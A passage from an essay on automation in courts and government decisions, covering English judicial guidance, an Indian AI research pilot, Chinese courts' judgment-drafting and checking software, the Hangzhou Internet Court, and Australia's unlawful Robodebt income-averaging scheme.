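Countries draw that boundary in different places. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, a law firm's summary of the English guidance for judges, reports a warning against using AI for legal research or analysis. *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (IANS, 2026) reports a minister's July statement that India was piloting an AI research assistant for judges, along with a tool for dictating and translating orders and judgments. Both tools assist a judge, but the research assistant has more influence on the result because it can affect which precedents the judge sees and is able to follow.

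By the late 2010s, Chinese courts had gone further, using software that warned of abnormal judgments. This reverses the usual referral, since the software checks the judge. Chesterman and colleagues describe a pilot in the Wujiang district of Suzhou, reported in 2017, in which software drafted the grounds of a criminal judgment, including the sentence, with one click. A judge who receives a finished draft has less reason to think the case through than one who receives a list of precedents, so this design carries the greatest risk that judges will approve drafts without reading them.

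Chesterman and colleagues write that the animated judge at the Hangzhou Internet Court can handle online trade disputes, copyright cases and claims about products sold online. The exchange they describe is a pre-trial question about evidence, which does not establish that the software decides who wins.

Outside the courts, machines already make some decisions without a person. Traffic cameras, for example, can issue fines automatically, and they work tolerably well because most cases depend on a number plate and a speed. Australia's Robodebt scheme handled more complicated facts badly. From 2016 it calculated welfare debts largely automatically by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the year, and it left them to prove the result wrong. Many had earned their money in only part of the year, so the scheme demanded repayments they did not owe. In 2019 the government conceded that a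 debt based on such averages alone was unlawful.
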